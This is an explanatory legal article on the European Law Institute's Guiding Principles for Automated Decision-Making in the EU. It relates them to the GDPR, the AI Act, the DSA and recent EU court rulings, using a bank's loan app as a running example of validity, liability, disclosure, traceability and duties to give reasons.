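# The European Law Institute's Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU

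## What the Principles are and which systems they cover

The Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU are twelve short rules for using automated systems that rate, recommend or decide. The European Law Institute (ELI) published them in May 2022. ELI is an independent non-profit organisation, with its secretariat at the University of Vienna, that researches European law and proposes improvements to it. It is not an EU institution, and its proposals are not binding. The Principles are meant for lawmakers, who may turn them into legislation, and for the businesses and authorities that run automated systems, which may adopt them voluntarily.

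Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a professor at Carlos III University of Madrid and a member of ELI's Executive Committee, wrote *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) with input from other ELI members. The ELI Council approved it on 22 April 2022, and ELI announced it on 9 May. It is an "Innovation Paper", part of a series that ELI launched in 2020 for new ideas from its members. *ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, ELI's page on the paper, describes such papers as typically no longer than ten pages and potentially more tentative than ELI's full projects. They need not rest on comprehensive research. This one is about twice the usual length, but it argues from statutes, draft laws and invented examples, and contains no study of how operators run their systems.

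Early reactions were favourable, but they came from two guests ELI had invited to its launch webinar on 30 May 2022, so they are weak evidence of what the wider profession thought. ELI summarised the event in *ELI Webinar on the ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles* (2022). Dirk Staudenmayer, head of the contract law unit in the European Commission's justice department, thought the paper would be useful to legislators, who had to ask whether existing private law could deal with autonomous AI. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, spoke mainly about how the rules on traceability, reasons, oversight and responsibility fit together. He also pointed out that the Principles may in some cases require a ban on an AI application. Guiding Principle 1, on compliance with law, supports this, since under it an operator may have to give up a system that cannot be made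 lawful.

### The problem and the laws behind it

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell starts from the complaint that EU rules on automation were scattered over many acts, partial in scope and unharmonised. Some applied to one sector, others to one type of system, such as the recommender systems that choose what a platform's users see. Several acts referred to "automated means" or algorithms without defining them. Transparency, explainability and human monitoring recurred as policy goals, but it was uncertain how to achieve them in practice, or at what cost. The Principles are an attempt to draw one coherent set of rules from this legislation.

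Two of the main acts behind the paper already applied in 2022. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, and its Article 22 deals with decisions based solely on automated processing. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 (P2B Regulation) requires online intermediaries and search engines to be open about how they rank the businesses that depend on them. Both remain in force, though amendments to the GDPR are pending and the P2B Regulation may not stay in force for long.

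The other four were still Commission proposals, all of which the EU has since adopted. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets duties for online intermediaries and platforms, including duties on content moderation and recommender systems, and has applied in full since February 2024. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, regulates the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, and has applied since May 2023. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers platform workers, including their management by algorithm. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

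Anyone reading the 2022 paper alongside the current statutes therefore has to convert some terms and article numbers. The draft AI Act's "user" is now a "deployer", and the transparency duties that the paper cites as Article 52 are in Article 50. The DSA references are easier to misread. In the paper, "article 17 DSA" means the rule on internal complaint-handling, which is Article 20 of the adopted act. The adopted Article 17 covers the statement of reasons that a platform owes its users, which the paper cites as Article 15.

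The EU has also postponed the AI Act's strictest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems, through a July 2026 amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under Article 1(40) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III to the AI Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For systems tied to the regulated products in Annex I, for instance as safety components, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. A system already on the market or in service before its date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However,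 providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A second, wider Digital Omnibus is still a proposal. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* explains that it would amend the GDPR and repeal the P2B Regulation, on the ground that the DMA and the DSA have superseded the latter. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating mandate dated 21 June 2026, still included the repeal in its title. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, but according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks could begin only once Parliament had settled its own. The DMA borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation, including the one for search engines, so Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation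 as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, argues that legislators would have to reopen the DMA before repealing the P2B Regulation.

### The twelve rules

The paper gives each Principle a sentence or two of text, followed by a commentary. In plain words, they come to this:

| No. | Subject | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Compliance with law | The system must obey the laws that would govern the same decision without automation. |
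| 2 | Non-discrimination against ADM | Automation alone is generally no reason to deny a decision legal effect. |
| 3 | Attribution | The system's decision counts as the operator's own. |
| 4 | Disclosure | People must learn that a machine is deciding, unless this is obvious, unnecessary or exempt by law. |
| 5 | Traceability | The system's design and operation must make it possible to trace any decision. |
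| 6 | Reasoned decisions | Complexity or opacity does not excuse an unreasoned or arbitrary decision. |
| 7 | Allocation of risks | The operator bears the risk that the system causes harm. |
| 8 | Rights and access to justice | Automation must not stop people from exercising their rights; a human route should exist. |
| 9 | Human oversight | The operator supervises the system in proportion to the risks and rights at stake. |
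| 10 | Human review | The operator offers a human re-examination of selected significant decisions. |
| 11 | Responsible ADM | Operators should weigh the effects of their systems on society. |
| 12 | Risk-based approach | The risk determines how the other Principles apply. |

"ADM" stands for automated decision-making. In Guiding Principle 2, "non-discrimination" means that an automated decision should not be treated as worthless. It does not refer to bias against people.

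### Placing a system

Applying these rules requires establishing whether a system is ADM, who operates it, whom it affects and what kind of result it delivers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell sets out the concepts for this in the opening chapters. The bank app that illustrates the disclosure rule is a good example to test them on. A loan applicant completes and submits a questionnaire in the app. The system assesses the applicant's creditworthiness, then accepts or refuses the request. Bank staff become involved only if the loan's conditions need further discussion.

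The definition has four elements, which are inputs (from people, machines or the system's surroundings), objectives set in advance, a technique for reaching them, and outputs. The bank's app has all four. Its inputs are the answers to the questionnaire and any credit score the bank buys from a credit bureau. Its objective is to identify the requests the bank is willing to grant, and its output is a yes or a no.

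The third element excludes almost nothing, because any technique qualifies. The definition is based on the one in the draft AI Act of 2021, which covered only software built with techniques on an annexed list. The paper drops the list and counts ordinary algorithms along with AI. EU lawmakers instead narrowed the AI Act's definition. In November 2021 the Council's Slovenian presidency had already proposed limiting the Act to systems that work out how to reach their objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling, and the adopted Act still covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce their outputs. So if the bank's app merely applied a fixed table of points drawn up by its credit department, it could fall outside the AI Act but would still be ADM. The word "decision" in the name is also misleading, because a film recommendation counts. Read literally, the definition covers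 a large share of all business software, so the later steps have to separate the trivial from the serious. ELI nevertheless used it again in its 2023 report on whether EU consumer law is ready for ADM.

Most of the Principles are addressed to the operator, meaning whoever controls the risks of the system and benefits from running it in a professional or public activity. This test comes from debates about liability, where a Commission expert group proposed it in 2019 and the European Parliament took it up in a resolution of October 2020. Contracts can help show who meets the test. For the loan app, the operator is the bank, even if a software company built the system. That company is the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or places it on the market, and only some of the Principles concern it.

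Control and benefit do not always point to the person who presses the button. In one of the paper's illustrations, a company sells a smart home system that opens the shutters and runs the sprinklers, and the operator is the company, not the household. The harder case is a bank that rents its scoring software from a vendor who keeps retraining the model. Both then have some control and both profit. The paper mentions the expert group's distinction between "frontend" and "backend" operators but does not work out how the two would share their duties. (The AI Act adds a confusion of its own. There, "operator" is a collective name for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so the ELI term corresponds to "deployer" alone.)

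The Principles apply to public authorities but not to purely personal use. One illustration concerns a tax office that scores taxpayers for their risk of evasion. Special rules for public services take precedence over the Principles, and legislators may also decide that some public tasks, such as settling disputes, should never be fully automated. In 2022, ELI published separate Model Rules for public bodies on assessing the impact of algorithmic systems before and during their use.

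The third step is to distinguish affected persons from third parties. An affected person is someone the system makes a decision about, or who relies on its output to make their own decision. This can be a consumer, a company or a group, such as the many small investors who trust a published rating of a fund. Anyone else the output has consequences for is a third party, such as a seller who loses customers after a bad rating or a manufacturer whose product the system does not recommend. Oddly, this means that a shopper who glances at a ranking of hotels is an affected person, while the hotel at the bottom, which may go out of business, is a third party. The distinction matters because the Principles on access to justice and human review refer to affected persons. But it is not firm, since the paper counts a "demoted" professional as a third party and, on the same page, lists being demoted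 among the things that happen to affected persons. A hotel that wanted human review could reasonably argue that the platform's system had made a decision about it.

The loan applicant's case raises no such doubt, and neither does the fourth step, which classifies the output. Ratings, rankings, predictions and recommendations are advisory outputs, which someone uses to make a later decision. A decision output directly changes a person's rights, status or interests. The paper's list of decisions includes refusing a request for credit, dismissing an employee, closing an account and removing content, so the app's automatic refusal is a decision output. The credit score is an input to the bank's system, but it is also the output of the credit bureau's system, which has to go through the same steps separately. The paper lists ratings as advisory, yet "scores" is the first verb in its list of decisions.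 Most likely, the first list refers to ratings that help their reader choose, and the second to scores that determine how others will treat the person scored.

Suppose now that the app only recommended a refusal and a clerk made the final decision. The output would be advisory, but the bank, which is already the operator, would be the one relying on it. The applicant would neither use the recommendation nor be directly subject to an automated decision. The scheme fits this very common arrangement badly, since it fits best where a consumer consults a ranking. However, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell extends the term "affected person" to some situations in which a system supports a decision, and expects operators to be able to explain decisions that a system has "made or assisted". The applicant should therefore keep some protection, though the text does not specify how much.

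The Principles cover both kinds of output, but decisions call for closer legal control. Some Principles matter only for decisions. The paper doesn't list these, so readers have to infer them from the commentaries. Under the commentary on Guiding Principle 6, for example, a ranking or recommendation needs no statement of reasons as long as the criteria behind it are transparent.

Under Guiding Principle 12, which is a single sentence, the Principles "shall be applied on a risk-based approach", so how strictly they apply depends on the risk. According to the commentary, risk varies with the type of decision, the context, the rights affected and the social implications. The commentary rejects uniform rules as unworkable, which is hard to dispute when the definition covers both film recommendations and dismissals. But it doesn't define risk classes or thresholds, provide a method of assessment,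 or assign anyone to check the operator's own assessment. It is also unclear whether a low risk only softens a Principle or can make it inapplicable. The commentary's two examples help a little, though most systems fall between them: a system that selects job applicants needs regular supervision, while one that allocates classrooms at a business school needs only occasional checks.

A bank grading the risk of its loan app can get some guidance from the AI Act, which lists systems by risk, while the Principles do not. If the app uses AI as the Act defines it and the applicants are individuals, the Act classes it as high-risk, and the bank would struggle to defend a lower grade under Guiding Principle 12. The Act's entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons, so it doesn't help when a small company applies through the same app. The company is still an affected person under the Principles,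 and the bank has to judge for itself how much care is needed when refusing a business loan.

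## When an automated decision is valid and who answers for it

A bank whose loan app falls under the Principles needs to know whether the app's refusals are legally valid and what the bank must answer for. Guiding Principles 1 and 2 cover validity, Guiding Principle 3 covers whose decision it is, and Guiding Principle 7 covers damage.

### The law that would bind a loan officer

Under Guiding Principle 1, the operator must ensure that the system's design and operation comply with the laws that apply to an equivalent procedure without automation. A lending app, like a human loan officer, may not refuse applicants because of their ethnic origin, even if nobody intended it and the pattern comes from old lending data. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell admits that this rule seems obvious, but uses it both to restrict automation and to permit it.

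The example of a restriction is debt collection. After a court has ordered enforcement, a system could find the debtor's bank accounts, seize the money and transfer it to the creditor without human involvement. But the law exempts some assets, other creditors may have prior claims, and the debtor may challenge the order. If some of these points need an individual assessment that the system cannot make, the operator has to build in a pause so that no money moves until the debtor's time to object has run out. When officials run the procedure, paperwork causes some of that delay, but automation removes it.

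A travel insurance app that pays out for delayed flights raises the same problem, but with a contract instead of a statute. The policy lists circumstances in which the insurer may pay less or nothing. The app can use a weather agency's data feed to establish that there was a storm. But if a court or an expert has to judge whether an exemption applies, the app must not make a final decision until they have done so.

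An operator needs no special authorisation to automate. The EU's 2020 crowdfunding regulation mentions automatic investing only in a recital, which treats it as a form of individual portfolio management. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell considers this enough to make automatic investing lawful if it follows the portfolio management rules. The commentary takes the same view of the DSA's rule on people who misuse a platform (Article 23 of the adopted act, Article 20 in the paper). Platforms must judge misuse "on a case-by-case basis", and a system may do this if it weighs all the relevant circumstances. The listed circumstances include the user's intention. Counting unfounded complaints is easy to automate, but inferring bad faith from them is much harder, and the commentary does not discuss this difference.

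Read literally, Guiding Principle 1 also does not require operators to obey rules written specifically for algorithms, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, because those rules have no equivalent for human decisions. The commentary refers more broadly to "applicable law" and treats the rules on platform work as an addition to ordinary labour law. Operators should follow the commentary, since the algorithm-specific rules bind them anyway.

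Comparing a system with a human procedure works well for loans, insurance claims and seizures, which people handled long before computers did, but badly for personalised ranking. A large booking site can order thousands of hotels differently for each of its millions of visitors, which no staff ever did by hand. The site could be compared to a travel agent who recommends a hotel, a printed catalogue, or a shop that puts some goods at eye level. Each comparison may imply different legal duties, and none accounts for the effect of repeating the choice millions of times a day. The commentary offers no method for choosing between them. EU legislators have largely avoided the problem by regulating rankings and recommender systems directly, in the P2B Regulation and the DSA, so an operator should start from those rules where they apply. Elsewhere, the operator has only general law, such as unfair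 commercial practices law, and the softer duty under Guiding Principle 11 to consider effects on society.

### Automation is not a defect in itself

Under Guiding Principle 2, a decision generally cannot be denied legal effect, validity or enforceability solely because it is automated. The principle does not concern bias against people, so it would not help women whom the loan app systematically refused. It would not protect the bank either, because the women would be challenging the refusals as sex discrimination, not objecting to automation.

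The idea comes from United Nations e-commerce law. The model laws of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) on electronic commerce (1996), electronic signatures (2001) and electronic transferable records (2017) are based on the principle that electronic form alone should not invalidate a transaction. Article 12 of the 2005 UN Convention on electronic communications in international contracts extends this principle to contracts that an automated system makes with a person or another system, which are not invalid merely because no human reviewed the individual steps or the result.

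Guiding Principle 2 goes much further than the Convention it is modelled on. The Convention covers international contracts, except those concluded for personal or household purposes, so it mostly concerns businesses that have chosen to trade with each other. The Principle covers every kind of decision, including those that one side imposes on the other, such as dismissals and tax assessments. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's own examples are closer to commerce. In them, a procurement system shortlists bidders by measurable criteria, and an auction platform prices and sells collateral. Both results have the same legal effect as if officials or auctioneers had produced them. Extending this rule to the dismissal of an employee needs a separate argument, and the commentary provides only part of one, by allowing exceptions.

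Lawmakers may limit the Principle or attach conditions to it, especially for decisions that affect fundamental rights or have other serious effects, such as a dismissal or a closed account. The DSA, for example, bars platforms from deciding internal complaints solely by automated means. Lawmakers may also impose special duties on automated systems, such as transparency or human review, without contradicting the Principle. According to the commentary, breach of such a duty does not invalidate the decision unless the law provides for that. A bank that failed to tell applicants about the automation might therefore face a sanction while its refusals remained valid. This is a weak point for applicants, because fining the bank does not get their requests reconsidered.

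### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR starts from the opposite default. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

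In 2022, Article 22 could still be read as a right that people had to invoke, and the ELI commentary calls it a right to object. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A bank had refused a woman a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it gave her only general information and said that it just supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would answer for the decisive step, since the bureau would fall outside Article 22 and the bank would not know how the score was produced.

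For the loan app, this can mean two automated decisions instead of one. If a low score from the bureau nearly always leads to a refusal, the bureau needs an exception under Article 22 for the score, and the bank needs one for the refusal. If the score is one factor among many, only the bank's decision counts as an automated decision. The judgment also doesn't fit ELI's division of outputs, under which a score that someone else uses would normally be advisory. Article 22 still applies to the bureau when a clerk at the bank routinely follows the score, so the label "advisory" offers less protection than the Principles suggest. None of this helps a small company that applies through the same app, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

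In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. Under the proposed text, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only where one of the three exceptions applies. To settle a dispute about the contract exception, the Commission also proposed that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Its stated aim was legal certainty, and there is a good case for the change. A clerk could in theory assess any loan request, so the contract exception would almost never apply if the possibility of a human decision ruled out necessity.

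Critics saw a larger shift. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argued that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that such decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention only a formality. These fears look somewhat overstated with regard to the change from a right to a permission, because a rule that allows automated decisions "only where" one of three conditions holds still forbids them in all other cases. The contract exception is more worrying, since jobs and loans both rest on contracts.

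The member states seem to have resisted the first change more than the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft of the mandate also returned to the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. But a recital in that draft keeps the Commission's point that a decision can be fully automated even if a human could make it. The recital adds that the operator should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. This safeguard is weak because it doesn't require the operator to consider whether a human decision would be less intrusive.

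The final mandate followed in October, after further changes to the package. White's summary of it covers personal data, biometrics and AI training but does not mention Article 22, so the June wording suggests the Council's direction but may not be its final position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, though the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the current Article 22 applies as the Court has interpreted it.

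Guiding Principle 2 is formally compatible with the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the Principle holds only "as a general rule" and its commentary accepts legal limits. Article 22 also determines whether a bank may decide by automated means, but does not itself determine whether a forbidden decision is void, which leaves room for national law. But the prohibition covers many of the decisions that people care about most, and those are forbidden unless an exception applies, which is the reverse of the general rule. The Principle therefore fits only minor decisions, decisions about companies, and decisions for which the operator has an exception. A bank would be mistaken to rely on it alone when refusing consumers.

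### Whose decision it is

Under Guiding Principle 3, a decision made by the system counts as the operator's own. If a bank's app accepts a loan request, the bank becomes the contracting party, and a refusal by the app is likewise the bank's refusal. The bank cannot disown the result on the grounds that a machine produced it, a software company built the machine, or the data came from a credit bureau. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law already contained a similar rule for messages, which attributed a message sent by an information system to the person who had programmed the system, or had someone else program it, to operate automatically.

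A malfunction does not change who a decision is attributed to, but it can affect whether the resulting contract is valid. Suppose a faulty update makes the bank's app grant loans at 0.4% interest instead of 4%. The contracts are still attributed to the bank, but it may try to prove that the system failed despite its due diligence and that this was an excusable mistake that makes the contracts void or voidable. The burden of proof is on the bank. Whether it succeeds depends on the applicable law of mistake, which differs between member states and which the Principles do not change.

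UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, has a more specific rule on unexpected outputs. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the party to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known this. An applicant who receives a loan at 0.4% when every competitor charges ten times as much should probably suspect an error, so the bank could escape the contract. If the fault had lowered the rate from 4% to 3.7%, the applicant would have had no reason to suspect an error, and this rule would not release the bank, however carefully it had tested the update.

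The UN test is better for contracts. It protects a customer who could not have noticed the error, whereas the ELI commentary concentrates on the operator's diligence and leaves out what the customer could have known. The UN test also gives a court something definite to examine. But it is no use outside contracts, so the ELI approach is still needed for a mistaken dismissal or a mistakenly deleted account.

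When a bank's customer also uses an automated system, attribution is harder on the customer's side than on the side of the bank and its vendor. Suppose the customer asks an AI assistant to compare loans and accept the cheapest one. As a private user, the customer is not an operator, so Guiding Principle 3 does not attribute the assistant's acceptance to them. The company that supplies the assistant may well meet the test of control and benefit, but attributing the acceptance to that company would make it the borrower, which no party wants.

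ELI addressed this in later work on consumer contracts. Its 2023 report on EU consumer law and ADM proposed attributing a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, while preserving the consumer's ordinary rights against the trader. ELI's 2025 Model Rules on digital assistants, which are also non-binding, develop this approach and add duties for the assistants' suppliers. This division is sensible because consumers get the contracts they used the assistant to make, while the supplier is the one who can design it safely.

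### Who pays for damage

Guiding Principle 7 covers who pays when an automated system causes harm. Attribution establishes only whose decision it was, and a system can cause harm without deciding anything, for instance by failing to respond. Under the principle, a university that delivers parcels with automated drones bears the risk that one of them crashes through a window. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell considers this reasonable because the operator is best placed to prevent such accidents and profits from the activity.

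The Principle allocates the risk of "any harm or damage" to the operator without exception, but the commentary qualifies this substantially. The operator is "not necessarily solely" responsible, since a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product and a seller for breach of contract. Bearing the risk also doesn't always mean paying. Following the European Parliament's resolution of October 2020, the paper reserves strict liability, which requires no fault, for systems on a list of high-risk ones. For all others, liability depends on fault. The Principle is therefore a more reliable guide to whom to sue than to whether the claim will succeed. Parliament intended the high-risk list for liability purposes, separate from the AI Act's list, and it never became law. The operator of a loan app is therefore not strictly liable merely because the AI Act classes the app as high-risk.

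EU law has since moved away from a general rule for operators. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault-based liability but helped victims prove their claims by giving them access to evidence and presuming that the fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims who sue an operator therefore depend mainly on national law, and the rules on proof vary between countries.

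The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If a defect in the drones' software injures a student, the student can claim against the manufacturer, whatever the university did or failed to do. But the directive is aimed at makers and suppliers of products, not their users. It also covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A person who loses a house purchase because an app wrongly refused the loan has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover.

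The GDPR gives that person a better claim. If the bank broke Article 22, for example by automating the refusal without a valid exception, Article 82 entitles the applicant to compensation for the resulting financial or non-material damage unless the bank proves that it was in no way responsible. This comes closer to Guiding Principle 7 than either liability directive. The claim still requires a breach of data protection law and damage caused by that breach, and causation is hard to show if a careful loan officer would also have refused the loan. The small company has no such claim and would have to rely on national contract or tort law, under which a bank is usually free to refuse a business loan.

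## Disclosure, traceability and reasons

An applicant refused by the bank's app can do little with the rules on validity and damages without knowing that a system made the decision, and why. Under Guiding Principles 4, 5 and 6, the bank must tell applicants that a system decides, be able to reconstruct any decision, and explain it. These duties are separate, though people often call all of them transparency. A bank could put a notice on the app's first screen and keep a perfect log of its decisions, but still send a refused applicant a single line without reasons.

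### Saying that a machine decides

Guiding Principle 4 requires the operator to disclose only that decision-making is automated. Other rules cover how the system weighs its data. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell compares the duty to the EU rule that advertising must be recognisable as advertising. People who know what they are dealing with can judge it more carefully and object where the law allows.

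The notice has to come early enough to be useful. A platform that manages its workers by algorithm can put it in a document that each worker receives by the first working day, and a public body can put it in the terms of a tender. If there was no earlier contact, the notice is due when the person starts to interact with the system. The bank's app should display the notice before the first question, because applicants can't tell from an online questionnaire whether a clerk will read it. A reply within seconds would reveal the automation, but only after the applicant has handed over the data.

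The notice should also mention the credit score. The text of the Principle refers only to "the decision", but the commentary extends the duty to any system that supplies an input. One sentence would be enough, such as "An automated system will accept or refuse your request, using your answers and an automated score from a credit bureau." The extension matters most when a clerk makes the final decision, because the bank could otherwise describe the process as human and not disclose the score that the clerk follows.

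Automation need not be disclosed if it is obvious. The paper's example is a robot at the entrance of an electronics shop that settles simple complaints. Customers can see that they are talking to a robot but may well assume that an employee approves the refund, so the automated decision may not be obvious to them. The test is whether an average user would realise that the decision is automated, given the interface, the type of decision and the audience, which may include children or elderly people. Disclosure can also be unnecessary in other cases, for instance when business partners have agreed on the system in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell advises care with these exceptions in consumer transactions and standard terms. That is sensible, as few customers would find a clause about automation deep in a bank's terms.

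Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR already require disclosure, but only for decisions that fall under Article 22. These include the app's automatic refusal and, since the SCHUFA judgment, many credit scores, but not every score that a clerk consults. The AI Act will close much of this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, but the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027. The transparency rule that the ELI paper cites, now Article 50, has generally applied since August 2026, but it concerns systems that converse with people, detect emotions or generate content, so it hardly applies to a loan questionnaire. For now, Guiding Principle 4 sets a stricter disclosure standard than the GDPR and the AI Act for a bank whose clerks decide with the help of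 a score.

### Being able to reconstruct a decision

Under Guiding Principle 5, the system's design and operation must make any decision traceable. General transparency gives everyone the same information about the criteria, whereas a trace covers the causes and steps that led to one output. A bank that has updated its model and overwritten the old data could be unable to find out why it refused a particular applicant, even if it had published its whole scoring policy.

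Nobody can log a decision after the event, so the provider has to build in logging before the system goes on sale. The operator has to make sure that the system it uses can log. To support these duties, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell borrows a scheme from the Commission's 2019 expert group on liability. The group proposed requiring producers to include logging where people would normally need the records to find out whether the technology had caused harm, as long as the cost is reasonable in view of the risk. If the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume whatever the victim needed them to prove, unless the other side disproved it. An operator who had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from the producer who had left out the logging.

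EU law gives operators no general claim of this kind. The bank should therefore create one in its contract with the software company by specifying what the system must record, who holds the records and who pays if they are missing.

The text and the commentary seem to conflict. The Principle requires traceability for "any decision", but the commentary calls it a technical possibility and says it is not an obligation for every output, since otherwise automation would save less time and money. Nor must every decision be traceable for the person affected. The two are compatible if the system records every decision and the operator reconstructs only some of them. When the bank refuses applicants, it cannot know which of them will complain, so logging only a sample would defeat the Principle. The bank saves money because its staff analyse a record only for an audit, a lawsuit or a request. The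 commentary allows affected persons to request a trace "in certain circumstances", but doesn't specify these circumstances or how long the operator must keep the records.

The illustration of the tax authority that scores taxpayers for their risk of evasion shows why both points matter. After several months, a group of taxpayers alleges that the system systematically gives foreigners higher scores, and sues to make the authority review the process and reassess the sanctions. The authority must be able to trace all the challenged decisions and produce the evidence. The commentary does not list the records this would take, but the authority would need at least:

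- each taxpayer's data as they stood on the day of the assessment, and where they came from;
- the version of the software in use that day, with its criteria, weights and thresholds;
- the score, and how much each criterion contributed to it;
- what officials did with the score, including any corrections and the sanction they imposed;
- the same records for taxpayers who have not complained, along with everyone's nationality.

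The last item would probably decide the case. The trace of one foreigner's score may contain only neutral criteria, such as frequent transfers to accounts abroad. The court can tell whether such a criterion puts foreigners at an unjustified disadvantage only by comparing them with nationals in a similar financial position. An authority that traced only the challenged decisions would satisfy the wording of Guiding Principle 5 but leave the main question unanswered.

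The AI Act's logging duties are firmer than the Principle but serve a somewhat different purpose. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. A provider of credit-scoring software might therefore comply even if its logs reveal malfunctions but not why a particular applicant was refused.

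Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while banks keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. Keeping logs for only six months would be risky for the tax authority, because the complaints arose only after several months and a lawsuit takes even longer. But data protection law limits how long the authority may store personal data.

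### Explaining the decision

Under Guiding Principle 6, an operator may not refuse to give reasons on the ground that its system is complex, opaque or unpredictable. People who don't know the reasons for a decision cannot tell whether it was correct and have little chance of challenging it. In the paper's illustration, a health insurer's app follows applicants on social media, predicts their future illnesses and rejects some applicants. The insurer must trace and explain these refusals, however varied or inaccurate its data. A good argument for requiring an explanation is that an honest one might well expose the insurer to a claim that it had no right to use such data at all.

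How detailed the reasons must be depends on the decision, the rights at stake, the complexity of the case and the cost to the operator. A dismissed employee needs extensive reasons to mount a defence. A platform that removes a post can simply name the law or house rule the post violated, such as a ban on hate speech. A ranking needs no individual statement of reasons as long as its criteria are public.

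The adopted DSA has made this last point partly out of date. The draft that the paper cites required a statement of reasons for removing content or disabling access to it. The final Article 17 also covers demotion, so a platform that ranks a post lower in the feed because it breaks the rules must give the post's author a statement of reasons. Ordinary ranking by relevance still doesn't require one.

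The commentary does not grade loan refusals. They belong nearer to dismissals than to deleted posts, because the consequences can be serious and the grounds lie in the applicant's own data, where mistakes are common enough to be worth checking. Here are two invented statements for the same refused loan. The first is deficient:

> Our scoring model assessed your request using many factors, including income, spending and payment history. Unfortunately, your profile does not meet our current lending criteria.

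The second is adequate:

> Our automated system has refused your request for a loan of €12,000 over four years. You stated a net income of €2,100 a month. Your regular costs are €1,450, including a €90 instalment that the credit bureau reported to us. After the loan payment of €287, you would have €363 left, and we require €400. Your credit score met our minimum and did not count against you. We would have accepted your request if you did not have the €90 instalment, or if you had asked for €10,000 over the same period. If any of these figures are wrong, you can send us proof and we will correct them.

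The bank could send the deficient statement to everyone it refuses. It names kinds of data but not the data that mattered, so an applicant who paid off the instalment last year would never discover the error. The adequate statement reveals one threshold and no formula, and it would be easy to produce because the app can fill in a template from its own log.

### What the GDPR now requires

In 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Article 15(1)(h) grants access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean no more than a general description. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet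 rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" but refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, as the adequate statement above does in its sentence about the instalment and the smaller loan.

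A company can no longer refuse outright to explain a decision by citing trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court of Justice therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

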